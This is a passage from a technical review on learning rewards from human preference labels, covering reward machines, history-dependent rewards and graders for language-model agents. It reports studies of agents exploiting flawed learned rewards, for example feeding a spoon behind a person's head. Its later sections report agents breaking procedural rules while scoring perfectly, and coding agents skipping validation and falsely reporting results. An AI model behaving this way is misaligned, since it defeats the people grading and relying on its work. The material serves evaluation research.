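An agent trained on the rule "has visited the near site" has no incentive to look, because the rule predicts 70 whether the site is full or empty. That is a mistake if the labeler wants the agent to have a key, but not if the labeler wants it to visit the site.

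Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, analyze when an agent should ask. The hidden fact in their study is a user's preference, such as a favorite drink. It is part of the objective and not of the environment, but the same reasoning about questions applies. They call an interaction ambiguous if even the best guess has at least a fixed chance $\varepsilon_0$ of being wrong. If a fraction $\gamma$ of $T$ interactions is ambiguous, an agent that never asks for clarification makes at least

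$$\varepsilon_0\gamma T$$

errors on average. If it asks $k$ questions each time, and each question divides the remaining possibilities evenly among $m$ answers, the number of errors is at most proportional to $\gamma T m^{-k}$. For example, if 400 of 1,000 interactions are ambiguous and a guess is wrong half the time, an agent that never asks makes 200 errors on those interactions. Two questions with four possible answers each would reduce this to about 25.

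The result for agents that never ask follows almost directly from the definition of ambiguity. How much it matters depends on whether cases stay ambiguous, and corrections after mistakes can also resolve them. Liang and colleagues tested this with language models that played 40 users of a household robot. The agents first learned the users' preferences and took a test without feedback. The researchers then changed the preferences, let the agents learn again, and tested them again.

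| Agent | Success before the change | Success after the change |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% |
| Asks before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% |
| Learns from corrections after acting | 67.9% | 68.3% |
| Does both | 70.5% | 68.8% |

The agent that learned only from corrections finished within three percentage points of the best agent without ever asking a question. Asking mainly prevented mistakes early in training. The agent that could only ask did badly after the change because it had stored the old answers and no longer treated those cases as ambiguous. In a second set of tests, on online shopping, the agent that could only ask did much better after the change than the agent without memory (56.0% against 27.0%), but corrections still helped more. An agent that asked once about the near site and stored the answer would likewise not ask again when the stock changed.

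Training can also discourage an agent from looking for information it needs. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, used a grid with an invisible path to a goal. A wrong step sends the agent back, so it has to find the path by trial and error and remember it for the rest of the episode. The researchers added a penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path. This did not change the best policy, but success fell to zero for all six network designs tested, because the agents learned to spend the rest of the episode on tiles they had already found to be safe. With an added bonus for visiting new places, the two best designs succeeded in 55% to 59% of episodes. A designer who wants an agent to check for a key should therefore make sure that small penalties don't stop it from learning to check.

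### A memory for named events

If the labeler wants the agent to visit the near site, the system has to store whether the visit took place. The designer can name the event, build a detector for it and use a reward machine with one state for before the visit and one for after.

A sensor at the near site would help, because it could detect the visit as it happens. A stamp that the agent can collect only there would also help. A better key sensor at the treasure would not help, because agents that arrive by either route hold identical keys. The designer has to plan in advance to record the visit, because there may be no way to confirm it later if the system doesn't store it.

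Naming the events makes the memory easier to inspect. The recurrent models of Early and colleagues supply both the reward and a memory, but no one specifies what that memory represents. However, naming events requires someone to choose them and build detectors that work.

Human scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the past. An ordinary reward machine gives a fixed reward for each transition, so a method that requires an exact fit may add states to explain random variation. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) introduces machines with noisy rewards and an algorithm for learning them, tested on two tasks. With such a machine, the designer can keep the two-state memory for the visit even if labelers sometimes give the same episode an 8 and sometimes a 10.

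### Predicting rewards and choosing actions

The agent may need to remember different things from the reward model. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, measure this by counting observations. The reward memory length $m_{\text{reward}}$ is the smallest number of recent observations that predicts the expected reward as well as the full history does. The transition memory length $m_{\text{transit}}$ is the same for the next observation. They prove that some optimal policy $\pi^*$ needs a memory no longer than the larger of the two:

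$$\ell_{\text{mem}}(\pi^*)\le\max(m_{\text{reward}},\,m_{\text{transit}})$$

An agent that remembers enough to predict rewards may therefore not remember enough to act well, as with the treasure in a locked room. Acting well can also take less memory than predicting rewards. When a task gives the sum of its Markov step rewards only at the end, that final reward depends on the whole episode, but the best action depends only on the current state. A label for a whole trajectory has the same form as this final reward.

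*Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2019) tries to meet both needs with one reward machine. In its main example, an agent presses a button in one room, which makes a cookie appear at random in one of two other rooms. The agent earns a reward of 1 for eating the cookie, but can see only the room it is in.

The smallest machine that predicts this reward has a single state and gives 1 whenever the agent eats a cookie. It contains no information about where the cookie might be. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore look for what they call a perfect machine, whose state $u_t$ makes the rest of the history unnecessary for predicting both the next observation and the reward:

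$$P(o_{t+1},r_t\mid h_t,a_t)=P(o_{t+1},r_t\mid o_t,u_t,a_t)$$

Here $h_t$ contains every observation so far and every earlier action.

For the cookie task, a perfect machine has four states: no cookie, a cookie in an unknown one of the two rooms, a cookie in the first room, and a cookie in the second. These states describe what the agent can infer about the present. The extended version, *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021), proves that a perfect machine exists whenever the agent can reach only finitely many beliefs, by giving the machine one state for each belief. So despite its name, a reward machine can use most of its memory to track hidden environment state.

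To find such a machine, Toro Icarte and colleagues minimize

$$\sum_{i,t}\log\big|N_{u_{i,t},\,\sigma_{i,t}}\big|$$

over all recorded steps $t$ of all episodes $i$. Here $\sigma$ is a high-level description of the current observation, such as "in the hallway", and $N_{u,\sigma}$ is the set of descriptions that have ever followed $\sigma$ while the machine was in state $u$. A machine scores well if its state rules out events that can't happen next. For example, if the agent has found the first room empty, a good machine rules out finding a cookie there until someone presses the button again.

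In the cookie task and a symbol-matching task, agents with learned machines performed almost as well as possible. Agents with LSTM memories made little progress, although they received the same high-level descriptions. However, the method can miss relevant information because it considers only which events are possible, not how likely they are. In one counterexample, pressing a button turns off a force that usually drags the agent downward. This changes the chance that a move succeeds but not what can happen, so the method may not store whether the force is on.

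Malegaonkar and colleagues use the term structural sparsity for rewards that a machine can reproduce without being perfect. In their hidden-path task, a machine with one state can give a reward of 1 at the goal and reproduce every return without storing any of the path. The reward can therefore be correct and still give the agent little direct help in learning what to remember.

They tested this by changing what the agent was rewarded for. With a reward only at the goal, the two best network designs succeeded in 16% and 17% of episodes. Adding a reward of 0.1 for each step forward along the path raised this to 75% and 67%. When the extra rewards were equally frequent but given for returning to familiar tiles, success fell to 7% and 2%, so frequent rewards alone didn't help. But the rewards for familiar tiles were also 128 times smaller, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of which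 behavior was rewarded.

### Separate machines for rewards and transitions

In the locked-room example of Wu and colleagues, the smallest reward machine stores whether the agent has visited the toilet but not whether it has the key. An agent in the corridor then gets the same inputs with or without the key, so it can't tell whether moving up will take it into the locked room.

A single machine with three states would work: no key, a key but no visit to the toilet, and a completed visit. A search for the smallest machine that predicts the reward would not find it, because two states are enough for that. Toro Icarte and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring their machine to predict observations as well. Wu and colleagues instead look for two machines, the smallest that predicts rewards (the reward machine) and the smallest that predicts the next observation (the transition machine).

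The same algorithm learns both machines. It first builds a tree in which every recorded sequence of events leads to its own state. It then merges states one pair at a time, skipping any merger that would require two different outputs for the same observation and action. If the data covers every state and transition and contains enough evidence to distinguish the states, the result is provably the smallest correct machine.

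Wu and colleagues compared the running time of their method with those of Abate and colleagues' hidden Markov approach and Hyde and Santos's integer program on grid tasks with three, four and five stages.

| Grid | Wu and colleagues | Hidden Markov approach | Integer program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 1.3 seconds | 104.0 seconds | 5.3 seconds |
| 4 × 4 | 3.9 seconds | Over 6,000 seconds | About 5,500 seconds |
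| 5 × 5 | 56.1 seconds | Timed out | Timed out |

On the middle grid, the new method was more than 1,000 times as fast as either alternative. Wu and colleagues left Toro Icarte and colleagues' method out of the comparison because, they argued, its running time and quality depend on how the user tunes the search.

The merging algorithm probably explains more of the speedup than the use of two machines. In a 25-by-25 grid with 10,000 recorded episodes, learning took 4,175 seconds when the reward learner received the transition machine's state and 4,253 seconds when it didn't. With 1,000 episodes, it took 412 seconds with the state and 26,977 seconds without it. Separating the two kinds of memory saved a lot of time when data was scarce. A standard learning agent that received its observation and the states of both machines learned the optimal policy in this grid.

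Separate machines also make some changes easier to handle. The designer can relearn the transition machine and keep the reward machine if the building's owner changes which door needs a key, or do the reverse if the labeler's wishes change.

But this division differs from the one between hidden environment state and a history-dependent objective. In the example with two key sites, the key affects only the reward. If trained on positions alone, Wu and colleagues' method would put a visit to the near site into the reward machine whether the labeler cared about the key or the visit. It would then make the same wrong prediction of 70 in deployment. The method also assumes a deterministic environment, so it can't represent a site that has a key 20% of the time. The designer would still need something like the four-case test to find out what the labeler values.

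### When the hidden state is in the labeler

A key sensor won't help if the missing variable is the labeler's mood or confidence. Kausik and colleagues model this case with an observed environment state $s_h$ and an unobserved internal state $u_h$ at step $h$:

$$s_{h+1}\sim P(\cdot\mid s_h,a_h),\qquad u_h\sim w_h(s_1,u_1,a_1,\dots,s_h,a_h),\qquad r_h=r_h(s_h,u_h,a_h)$$

The environment is Markov, but the labeler's internal state can depend on everything that happened earlier.

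Kausik and colleagues argue that results about POMDPs don't apply here, even though the problem looks like a POMDP with hidden state $(s,u)$. Those results require the hidden state to be Markov, which means the current $s$, $u$ and action must be enough to predict the next $s$ and $u$. Here the next $u$ can also depend on earlier steps. Making $u$ a list of the whole history would fix this, and the one-problem view relies on the same translation. But with $S$ environment states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, the number of hidden states can then grow like $(SA)^H$. There are few guarantees for POMDPs with so many more hidden states than observations. The only one Kausik and colleagues know of assumes that the learner sees the reward and that the reward depends only on observed states. Their objection is therefore mostly about how much data the learner needs, since the translation is possible.

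They measure the cost of learning by regret, the total return lost over $T$ episodes compared with the best policy. One of their algorithms estimates the transitions and the rewards separately. Leaving out logarithms, Kausik and colleagues prove that its regret is at most on the order of

$$\Big(pS\sqrt{HA}+\sum_{h}\sqrt{d_{E,h}\,d_{C,h}}\Big)\sqrt T$$

where $p$ is the number of steps per episode at which the labeler gives feedback, and the sum covers those steps. The quantities $d_{E,h}$ and $d_{C,h}$ measure how complicated the reward can be at step $h$.

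The term with $S$ comes from learning the transitions. If the learner treated the whole history as the state, the number of histories would replace $S$. With ten states, four actions and ten steps, that would be about $40^{10}$, or $10^{16}$, instead of 10. The algorithm avoids this increase by using the fact that only the reward depends on the past. The sum can still be very large if the reward depends on the past in a complicated way.

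A combination lock shows how large the difference can be. It has $H$ digits with $A$ options each, and an agent that turns the dial may hear a click if every digit so far is correct. With four digits, ten options and reliable clicks, the agent can find the digits one by one in at most 40 tries in total. If it gets feedback only after the last digit, it may have to try all 10,000 combinations. Kausik and colleagues prove that in this second case any algorithm has regret at least on the order of $\sqrt{A^HT}$.

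Their own algorithm can't take full advantage of the clicks. It learns the reward at each digit separately, and its guarantee is still exponential in the number of digits. They get a better guarantee for a method called GOLF, which treats the history as the state and learns the long-term value of each action directly, without a separate model of the transitions. Its value estimates for one digit depend on those for the next, so progress on the early digits makes the later ones easier. For the four-digit lock with clicks, the relevant measure of difficulty is 10, while the usual measure is at least 9,998.

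Using the whole history as the state is wasteful for learning the transitions, but it can work well for learning values when feedback comes at every step. These are worst-case guarantees, which don't show how much real labelers' feedback would help. Kausik and colleagues recommend learning values from histories when feedback builds up step by step, using one network for all steps so that it can share what it learns across them. When feedback doesn't build up this way, they consider separate models of the transitions and rewards good enough.

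In the key task, the equivalent of a click would be a label given when the agent reaches the key site. It would help the learner find out sooner which event matters. But during training, a labeler who cares about the key and one who cares about the visit would both approve at that point, so the extra labels wouldn't show which labeler gave them.

### When one memory is enough

A designer can use a single memory without finding out what it represents if the dynamics, the record and the range of behavior all stay the same. New episodes are then like the training episodes, so a rule that predicted the earlier labels should also predict the new ones. For example, if the near site always has a key, the reward model can track either the key or the visit. The agent may still need a separate memory for anything that affects its movements but not its reward.

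A change in the dynamics can break the link between a past event and a present fact. If the near site runs out of keys, a visit there no longer shows that the robot has one. A change in the record can also remove the evidence that the model relies on. If a new robot starts recording only after it has passed the near site, a model that bases reward on a recorded visit will give the robot no reward, even if it holds a key.

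The range of behavior is the hardest of these to keep fixed, because training is meant to change what the agent does. An agent that maximizes the learned reward may look for episodes that were rare in the data, such as long stays in the treasure zone without a key, which Early and colleagues' network wrongly began to reward. A designer who keeps using a single memory should therefore collect new labels as the agent's behavior changes, especially for episodes that earn a high reward in an unfamiliar way.

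## What a better prediction score does and does not show

To find out whether a reward model needs the past, a designer can train one model that scores each step separately and another that also receives the earlier steps, then compare how well they predict labels not used in training. If the second model predicts better, separate scores for the recorded steps were probably not enough to predict this labeler's judgments of these episodes. The result doesn't show why they weren't enough, and even this conclusion depends on a fair comparison.

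Let $L_{\text{step}}$ and $L_{\text{hist}}$ be the average cross-entropy of the two models on the held-out labels. A star marks the lowest value that any model of the same kind could reach with the same inputs, and $e$ is how far the trained model is from that value. The difference then has two parts:

$$L_{\text{step}}-L_{\text{hist}}=\underbrace{(L^*_{\text{step}}-L^*_{\text{hist}})}_{\text{value of the past}}+\underbrace{(e_{\text{step}}-e_{\text{hist}})}_{\text{quality of the fit}}$$

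The value of the past can't be negative, because a model can ignore the earlier steps. It is zero if the labels follow a Markov reward over the record. How well each network fits the labels depends on its size, how well its architecture suits the task, and how carefully it was tuned. A larger network can therefore get a better prediction score even if the labels don't depend on the past.

If the past does improve prediction, the reason could be hidden environment state, a history-dependent objective or a rating habit such as the peak-end rule. It could also be that labelers have to infer what happened from scattered clues.

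The size of the difference also depends on the data. In the key task, when a loop is compared with its reverse, the step-by-step model has a loss of $\ln 2\approx0.69$, while a good model with a memory has almost none. If one comparison in twenty is of this kind and the models do equally well on the rest, the average difference is only 0.035. If every agent in the data fetches the key first, the difference disappears, even though the labeler's objective is the same.

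### Preference Transformer

Simulated tasks that hide state by design can't show how often human labels need the past. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, used labels from people. Their model replaces the usual return with a weighted sum:

$$G(\xi)=\sum_t w_t(\xi)\,r_t(\xi_{\le t})$$

The reward $r_t$ can depend on everything in the clip up to step $t$, and the weight $w_t$ on the whole clip. If the weights are equal and each reward uses only the current step, this is the standard model. Kim and colleagues give two reasons for the change: the state may leave out information about the task, and people are sensitive to remarkable moments when they rate clips. A better fit wouldn't show whether the missing information or this rating habit mattered.

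Kim and colleagues labeled the clips themselves. They watched pairs of three-second videos, each covering 100 steps, and made between 100 and 1,000 comparisons per dataset. They trained three reward models on the same labels: a network that scores each step separately, Early and colleagues' LSTM, and their own transformer. They then used each learned reward to train agents from stored episodes with a standard algorithm.

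The tasks were AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze; locomotion with two simulated robots, one walking and one hopping; and Robosuite, where a robot arm lifts a cube or moves a can. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with labels from a program that always picked the clip with the higher total of the benchmark's own rewards. The table gives average scores over eight runs. Robosuite scores are success rates. On the other tasks, a random agent scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

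| Tasks | Labels | Step by step | Recurrent | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | People | 20.16 | 24.29 | 49.35 |
| AntMaze | Programmed | 26.31 | 38.97 | 50.00 |
| Locomotion | People | 62.43 | 70.98 | 83.72 |
| Locomotion | Programmed | 79.60 | 85.56 | 80.10 |
| Robosuite | People | 72.81 | 68.69 | 74.66 |
| Robosuite | Programmed | 77.31 | 73.37 | 77.63 |

These numbers measure how well the trained agents did on the benchmark's own reward or success test, not how well the reward models predicted labels. Kim and colleagues don't report accuracy on held-out human labels. An agent may do better because its learned reward is easier to learn from, even if that reward predicts labels no better. Kim and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the transformer's good results with programmed labels.

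The programmed labels are a useful control because they come from a Markov reward. In AntMaze, the transformer beats the step-by-step model by 29 points with human labels and by 24 points with programmed ones. Neither a history-dependent objective nor a rating habit can explain the 24-point gap, so most of the transformer's advantage with human labels may be unrelated to how people judge.

Access to the past doesn't guarantee a better result. The recurrent model did worse than the step-by-step model on Robosuite and on two of the four AntMaze datasets. In the harder of those two, its agents never reached the goal.

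The labelers watched video, while the models received the simulator's states and actions. Anything visible in the video but missing from those states would be hidden environment state. But the labeling instructions mostly concern the present, such as whether the robot has fallen or is moving away from the goal. A Markov reward can express these if the state includes the robot's posture and velocity. The instruction to reach the goal "without wandering" more likely depends on the path.

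A separate experiment gives more direct evidence that the past can help. Kim and colleagues used 300 comparisons to train a one-legged robot to do double backflips, and the step-by-step model failed. They say the reward has to account for the number of rotations. Like the bit in the key task, that number could be a present fact or a description of past events.

### A better-tuned Markov reward

In locomotion, the transformer beat the step-by-step model by 21 points with human labels, but by less than one point with programmed labels. This suggests that people's judgments depended on more than the current step. But about 86% of the 21-point advantage came from one dataset, where the step-by-step model averaged 11.56 with a standard deviation of 30.27. Such erratic results can also be a sign of poor training.

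Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, trained their own step-by-step model on the same human labels, tuning it carefully and using random parts of each clip. Their model scored 70.20 on the dataset where the original model had scored 11.56. It averaged 87.8 on locomotion, compared with 83.7 for the transformer, and 79.7 on Robosuite, compared with 74.7. It beat the transformer on five of the eight datasets.

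Their main method has no separate reward network. It uses the action value $Q(s,a)$, the discounted total that an agent expects after taking action $a$ in state $s$. If $V(s')$ is the value of the next state and $\gamma$ the discount factor, then $Q$ implies a reward:

$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')]$$

Hejna and Sadigh put this reward into the Bradley–Terry model and train $Q$ on the labels directly. The implied reward is still Markov. This method also beat the transformer on five of the eight datasets, with less than a tenth of the parameters.

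Training a Markov model better was enough to remove the transformer's average advantage on these eight datasets. This doesn't prove that the labels were Markov, because a transformer tuned with the same care might have improved too. Hejna and Sadigh took the transformer's scores from the original paper and ran their own models five times instead of eight. They didn't test AntMaze, where the transformer had its largest advantage.

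### Accurate reward models, poor agents

A reward model that predicts held-out labels better in a fair comparison may still not produce a better agent. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons labeled using a programmed reward. They tested the models on 1,770 comparisons between new trajectories, then trained agents on the learned rewards.

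| Task | Accuracy on test comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a robot arm to a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch on a person's arm | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave a higher score to the poor agent than to the one trained on the true reward. The algorithm was therefore finding behavior that scored well under the learned reward.

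In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in most training trajectories. The reward model learned to give higher reward for a lower signed distance between spoon and mouth, which keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth. This worked for trajectories that stayed in front of the face, but an agent trained on it could get more reward by moving the spoon behind the person's head.

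The held-out comparisons did not reveal the problem because they came from the same source as the training data. Tien and colleagues generated both by making an expert agent act at random some of the time. If training an agent on the learned reward makes a behavior up to $M$ times as common as in the test data, the model's error rate can rise by a factor of up to $M$. Suppose one test comparison in a thousand shows a spoon behind the head, and the model gets all of these wrong. These errors lower its test accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, but the model will be wrong every time about an agent that always moves the spoon there.

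In another version of the feeding task, Tien and colleagues hid the variables that describe the food. The success rate fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot still brought the spoon close to the mouth, but it spilled the food on the way. An agent that couldn't observe the food but learned from the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, so the hidden variables mattered for the reward but not for choosing actions. A model with a memory might have predicted the labels better, because an earlier tilt of the spoon is evidence that the food has fallen off. That improvement would have been a sign of hidden environment state, which could be fixed by recording the variables that describe the food.

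Tien and colleagues don't report test accuracy for this model, so it isn't clear whether held-out labels would have revealed the problem. They do report that its EPIC distance from the true reward on ordinary training data was 0.684, compared with 0.165 when the model could observe the food. EPIC leaves out differences between rewards that have no effect on the best behavior. The large distance was a clear warning, but calculating it requires the true reward, which a designer who relies on human labels doesn't have.

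In the itch-scratching task, the rule for a successful scratch depends partly on where the tool touched the arm before. The reward model received the tool's previous position and force but still didn't learn the rule. Agents did much better when Tien and colleagues added a variable for whether a scratch had just happened. A model may therefore gain nothing from the past because it failed to use it, so a lack of improvement doesn't prove that the record is complete.

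Labeling the agent's new behavior isn't always enough to make the agent perform well. In one experiment, Tien and colleagues repeatedly sampled ten trajectories from the latest agent, labeled them, and continued training both the reward model and the agent. After 50 rounds, the reward model's test error was very low, but the agent still performed poorly.

### Final states and full transcripts

People who evaluate language-model agents face a similar choice about what to give the grader. The grader, which may be a program or another language model, may get only the final state, only the agent's last reply, or the whole transcript. Graders that get less than the whole transcript miss some errors because they lack evidence and others because they score the wrong thing.

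In *NFTBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built 510 tasks in which agents manage non-fungible tokens, unique digital items whose owners are listed on a blockchain. They compared three graders. One checks the final state, another also compares it with the initial state, and the third replays every transaction. They inserted violations into correct runs to find out which ones each grader misses.

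| Inserted violation | Cases | Final state | Initial and final state | Every transaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending away an extra asset | 285 | 2.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Letting another account move a token, then revoking permission | 254 | 0% | 5.9% | 100% |
| Changing something before asking a required question | 13 | 0% | 92.3% | 100% |

The percentages are detection rates. None of the graders rejected any of 366 legal variations.

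An asset's absence from the account is part of the present state, but a grader needs to know what was there before to notice the loss. A single earlier snapshot supplies that missing evidence. The temporary permission usually leaves no trace in the final permissions, so the grader has to look at the steps in between. It still doesn't require a history-dependent objective, because a Markov reward could subtract points at every step while the forbidden permission is active. A transcript grader can therefore beat a final-state grader even when a sum of Markov step rewards would be enough.

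Such violations were rare in ordinary runs. Of 3,195 runs by 15 models, the final-state grader accepted 63 that the full grader rejected, or about 2%. This difference still swapped two pairs of neighboring models in the ranking.

Rules about the order of steps are closer to a history-dependent objective. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, simulated a customer-support desk where an agent must check that a customer is eligible before issuing a refund. In some runs, the agent skips the check but gives an eligible customer the correct refund. Whether someone has a reason to object to these runs depends on whether they want the agent to follow the procedure or care only about paying the right people the right amount.

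Mohammadi made each faulty run by changing one step of a correct run, then measured how much more often a judge flagged the faulty version. Without the correct runs for comparison, a language model given only the request and the reply would have seemed to detect between 34% and 76% of the faults in four categories that leave the reply unchanged. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so it was not detecting the faults.

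A second experiment varied what the judge could read and what it had to do. The table gives the difference in flag rates for the 200 faults that don't change the reply.

| Judge reads | Told to judge the reply | Told to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Only the request and reply | 0 | About 0 |
| All steps | 0.69 | 1.00 |

When the judge saw only the reply, it lacked the evidence it needed, whatever its instructions. When it saw all the steps but was asked to judge the reply, it still missed about a third of the faults. It flagged all 100 refunds that were for the wrong amount or lacked the eligibility check, but only 6 of 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order again instead of reading the refund policy. The judge had the necessary evidence in those runs and missed the faults because its objective was limited to the reply.

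A judge can also be wrong even when it has the evidence and the right instructions. Mohammadi added invented promises to some replies, such as a claim to have canceled a subscription that appears nowhere else in the transcript. The step-checking judge flagged one of the four promises every time, but flagged the other three only once in 42 runs. These results come from one small model and one simulated desk, so the rates may not apply elsewhere.

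*Claw-Eval* (2026) found the same type of error in a broader test. A language-model judge received full transcripts and the grading code, but missed 12 of 27 safety violations. When it also received the server's audit logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two more false alarms. A program that compared the agent's actions with fixed rules caught the violations, so the judge's problem was applying the rules.

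Many runs with a perfect outcome score still break a procedural rule. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 customer-service runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had earned the full reward on the τ²-bench benchmark, and found at least one procedural violation in 48 of them. The benchmark scores the final database and what the agent tells the user, so giving its grader the transcript would not change the scores unless the scoring rule also changed.

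How much this matters depends on the rule. Across all 140 of the model's runs, the most common violation was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which may be harmless. *AgentLens* (2026) gives more serious examples for coding agents, including skipped validation and false reports about the final state. It argues for reviewing full transcripts because such behavior is visible there even when the automatic checks pass.

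Graders can also reject good work. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) had experts label 1,302 runs by web agents. The benchmarks' own rules passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful. In one case, the grader had all the evidence, but its rule required the exact wording "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park.

The language-model judges in the study more often made the opposite mistake of calling a failed run successful. For each judge, at least 30% of the runs it called successful were failures according to the experts. Some of these mistakes came from missing evidence. In one run, an agent opened the wrong product page but described it as the right one, and a judge without screenshots marked the run successful. But more evidence didn't reliably help. One judge's precision, the share of its "successful" verdicts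 that were correct, was 64.5% with a screenshot of the final page and 62.1% when it also received a text description of the page. The judges were models from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may make fewer such mistakes.

### An evaluation procedure

An evaluation can test the explanations one at a time, starting with the record. The designer trains the same network several times, with equal effort spent on tuning, and changes only what it receives in addition to the current step:

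1. nothing,
2. the earlier steps of the same episode,
3. the earlier steps of a different episode,
4. a fact that may be missing from the record, such as whether the agent holds a key,
5. both that fact and the earlier steps of the same episode.

If the wrong history helps as much as the right one, the improvement comes from the network or its training. Programmed Markov labels, like those of Kim and colleagues, provide another check. They don't depend on the past, so if a model that uses history predicts them better, the advantage comes from how the model was fitted. If adding the key to the record removes the benefit of the past, the record lacked the key or something that changes with it. In the original key task, this would happen whether the labeler cared about the key or the visit. If the past still helps after the key is added, the labels may depend on another missing fact, a rating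 habit or past events.

The next stage uses the four-case test to separate the past from the present. The designer should report accuracy on the unusual cases separately. If they make up 10 of 1,000 held-out comparisons, a model can get them all wrong and still score 99%. Comparing the model's score for each altered episode with its score for the original also helps, as Mohammadi did with faulty and correct runs. Labelers should also be able to rewatch the episodes.

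The designer then changes the dynamics without retraining the reward models and collects a few new labels. In the task with two key sites, a few labels are enough once the near site has a key only 20% of the time. A labeler who can see the key and cares about it would score the near route 70 three times in a row with probability only $0.2^3$, or 0.8%.

Wang and colleagues tested language-model agents on pairs of tasks with the same instruction but one different fact about the initial state. In one pair, a user wants to give away a token but keep the money in an account attached to it. If the account is unlocked, the agent should withdraw the money and then transfer the token. If it is locked, the agent should stop. The best of the 15 models succeeded in both versions of 42 out of 45 pairs, while three models did so for at most two. An agent or a grader that has learned a fixed sequence of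 actions will fail one of the two versions.

Finally, the designer trains an agent on each candidate reward and scores every agent under every explanation that the earlier tests haven't ruled out. The table shows these scores for the three routes in the example with two key sites.

| Agent's route | Return if the key matters | Return if the visit to the near site matters | Return if both matter |
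|---|---|---|---|
| Near site only | 14 | 70 | 14 |
| Far site only | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Near site, then far site if the near one is empty | 42 | 42 | 42 |

The table also helps a designer who is uncertain about the labeler's objective. Let $p$ be the probability that only the key matters, and suppose that otherwise only the visit matters. The near route then has an expected return of $14p+70(1-p)=70-56p$. This is higher than the 42 from checking the near site first when $p$ is below one half. When $p$ is above one half, the designer should choose the agent that checks the near site first. The agent that always uses the far site is never the best choice here, even if the designer is certain that only the key matters.
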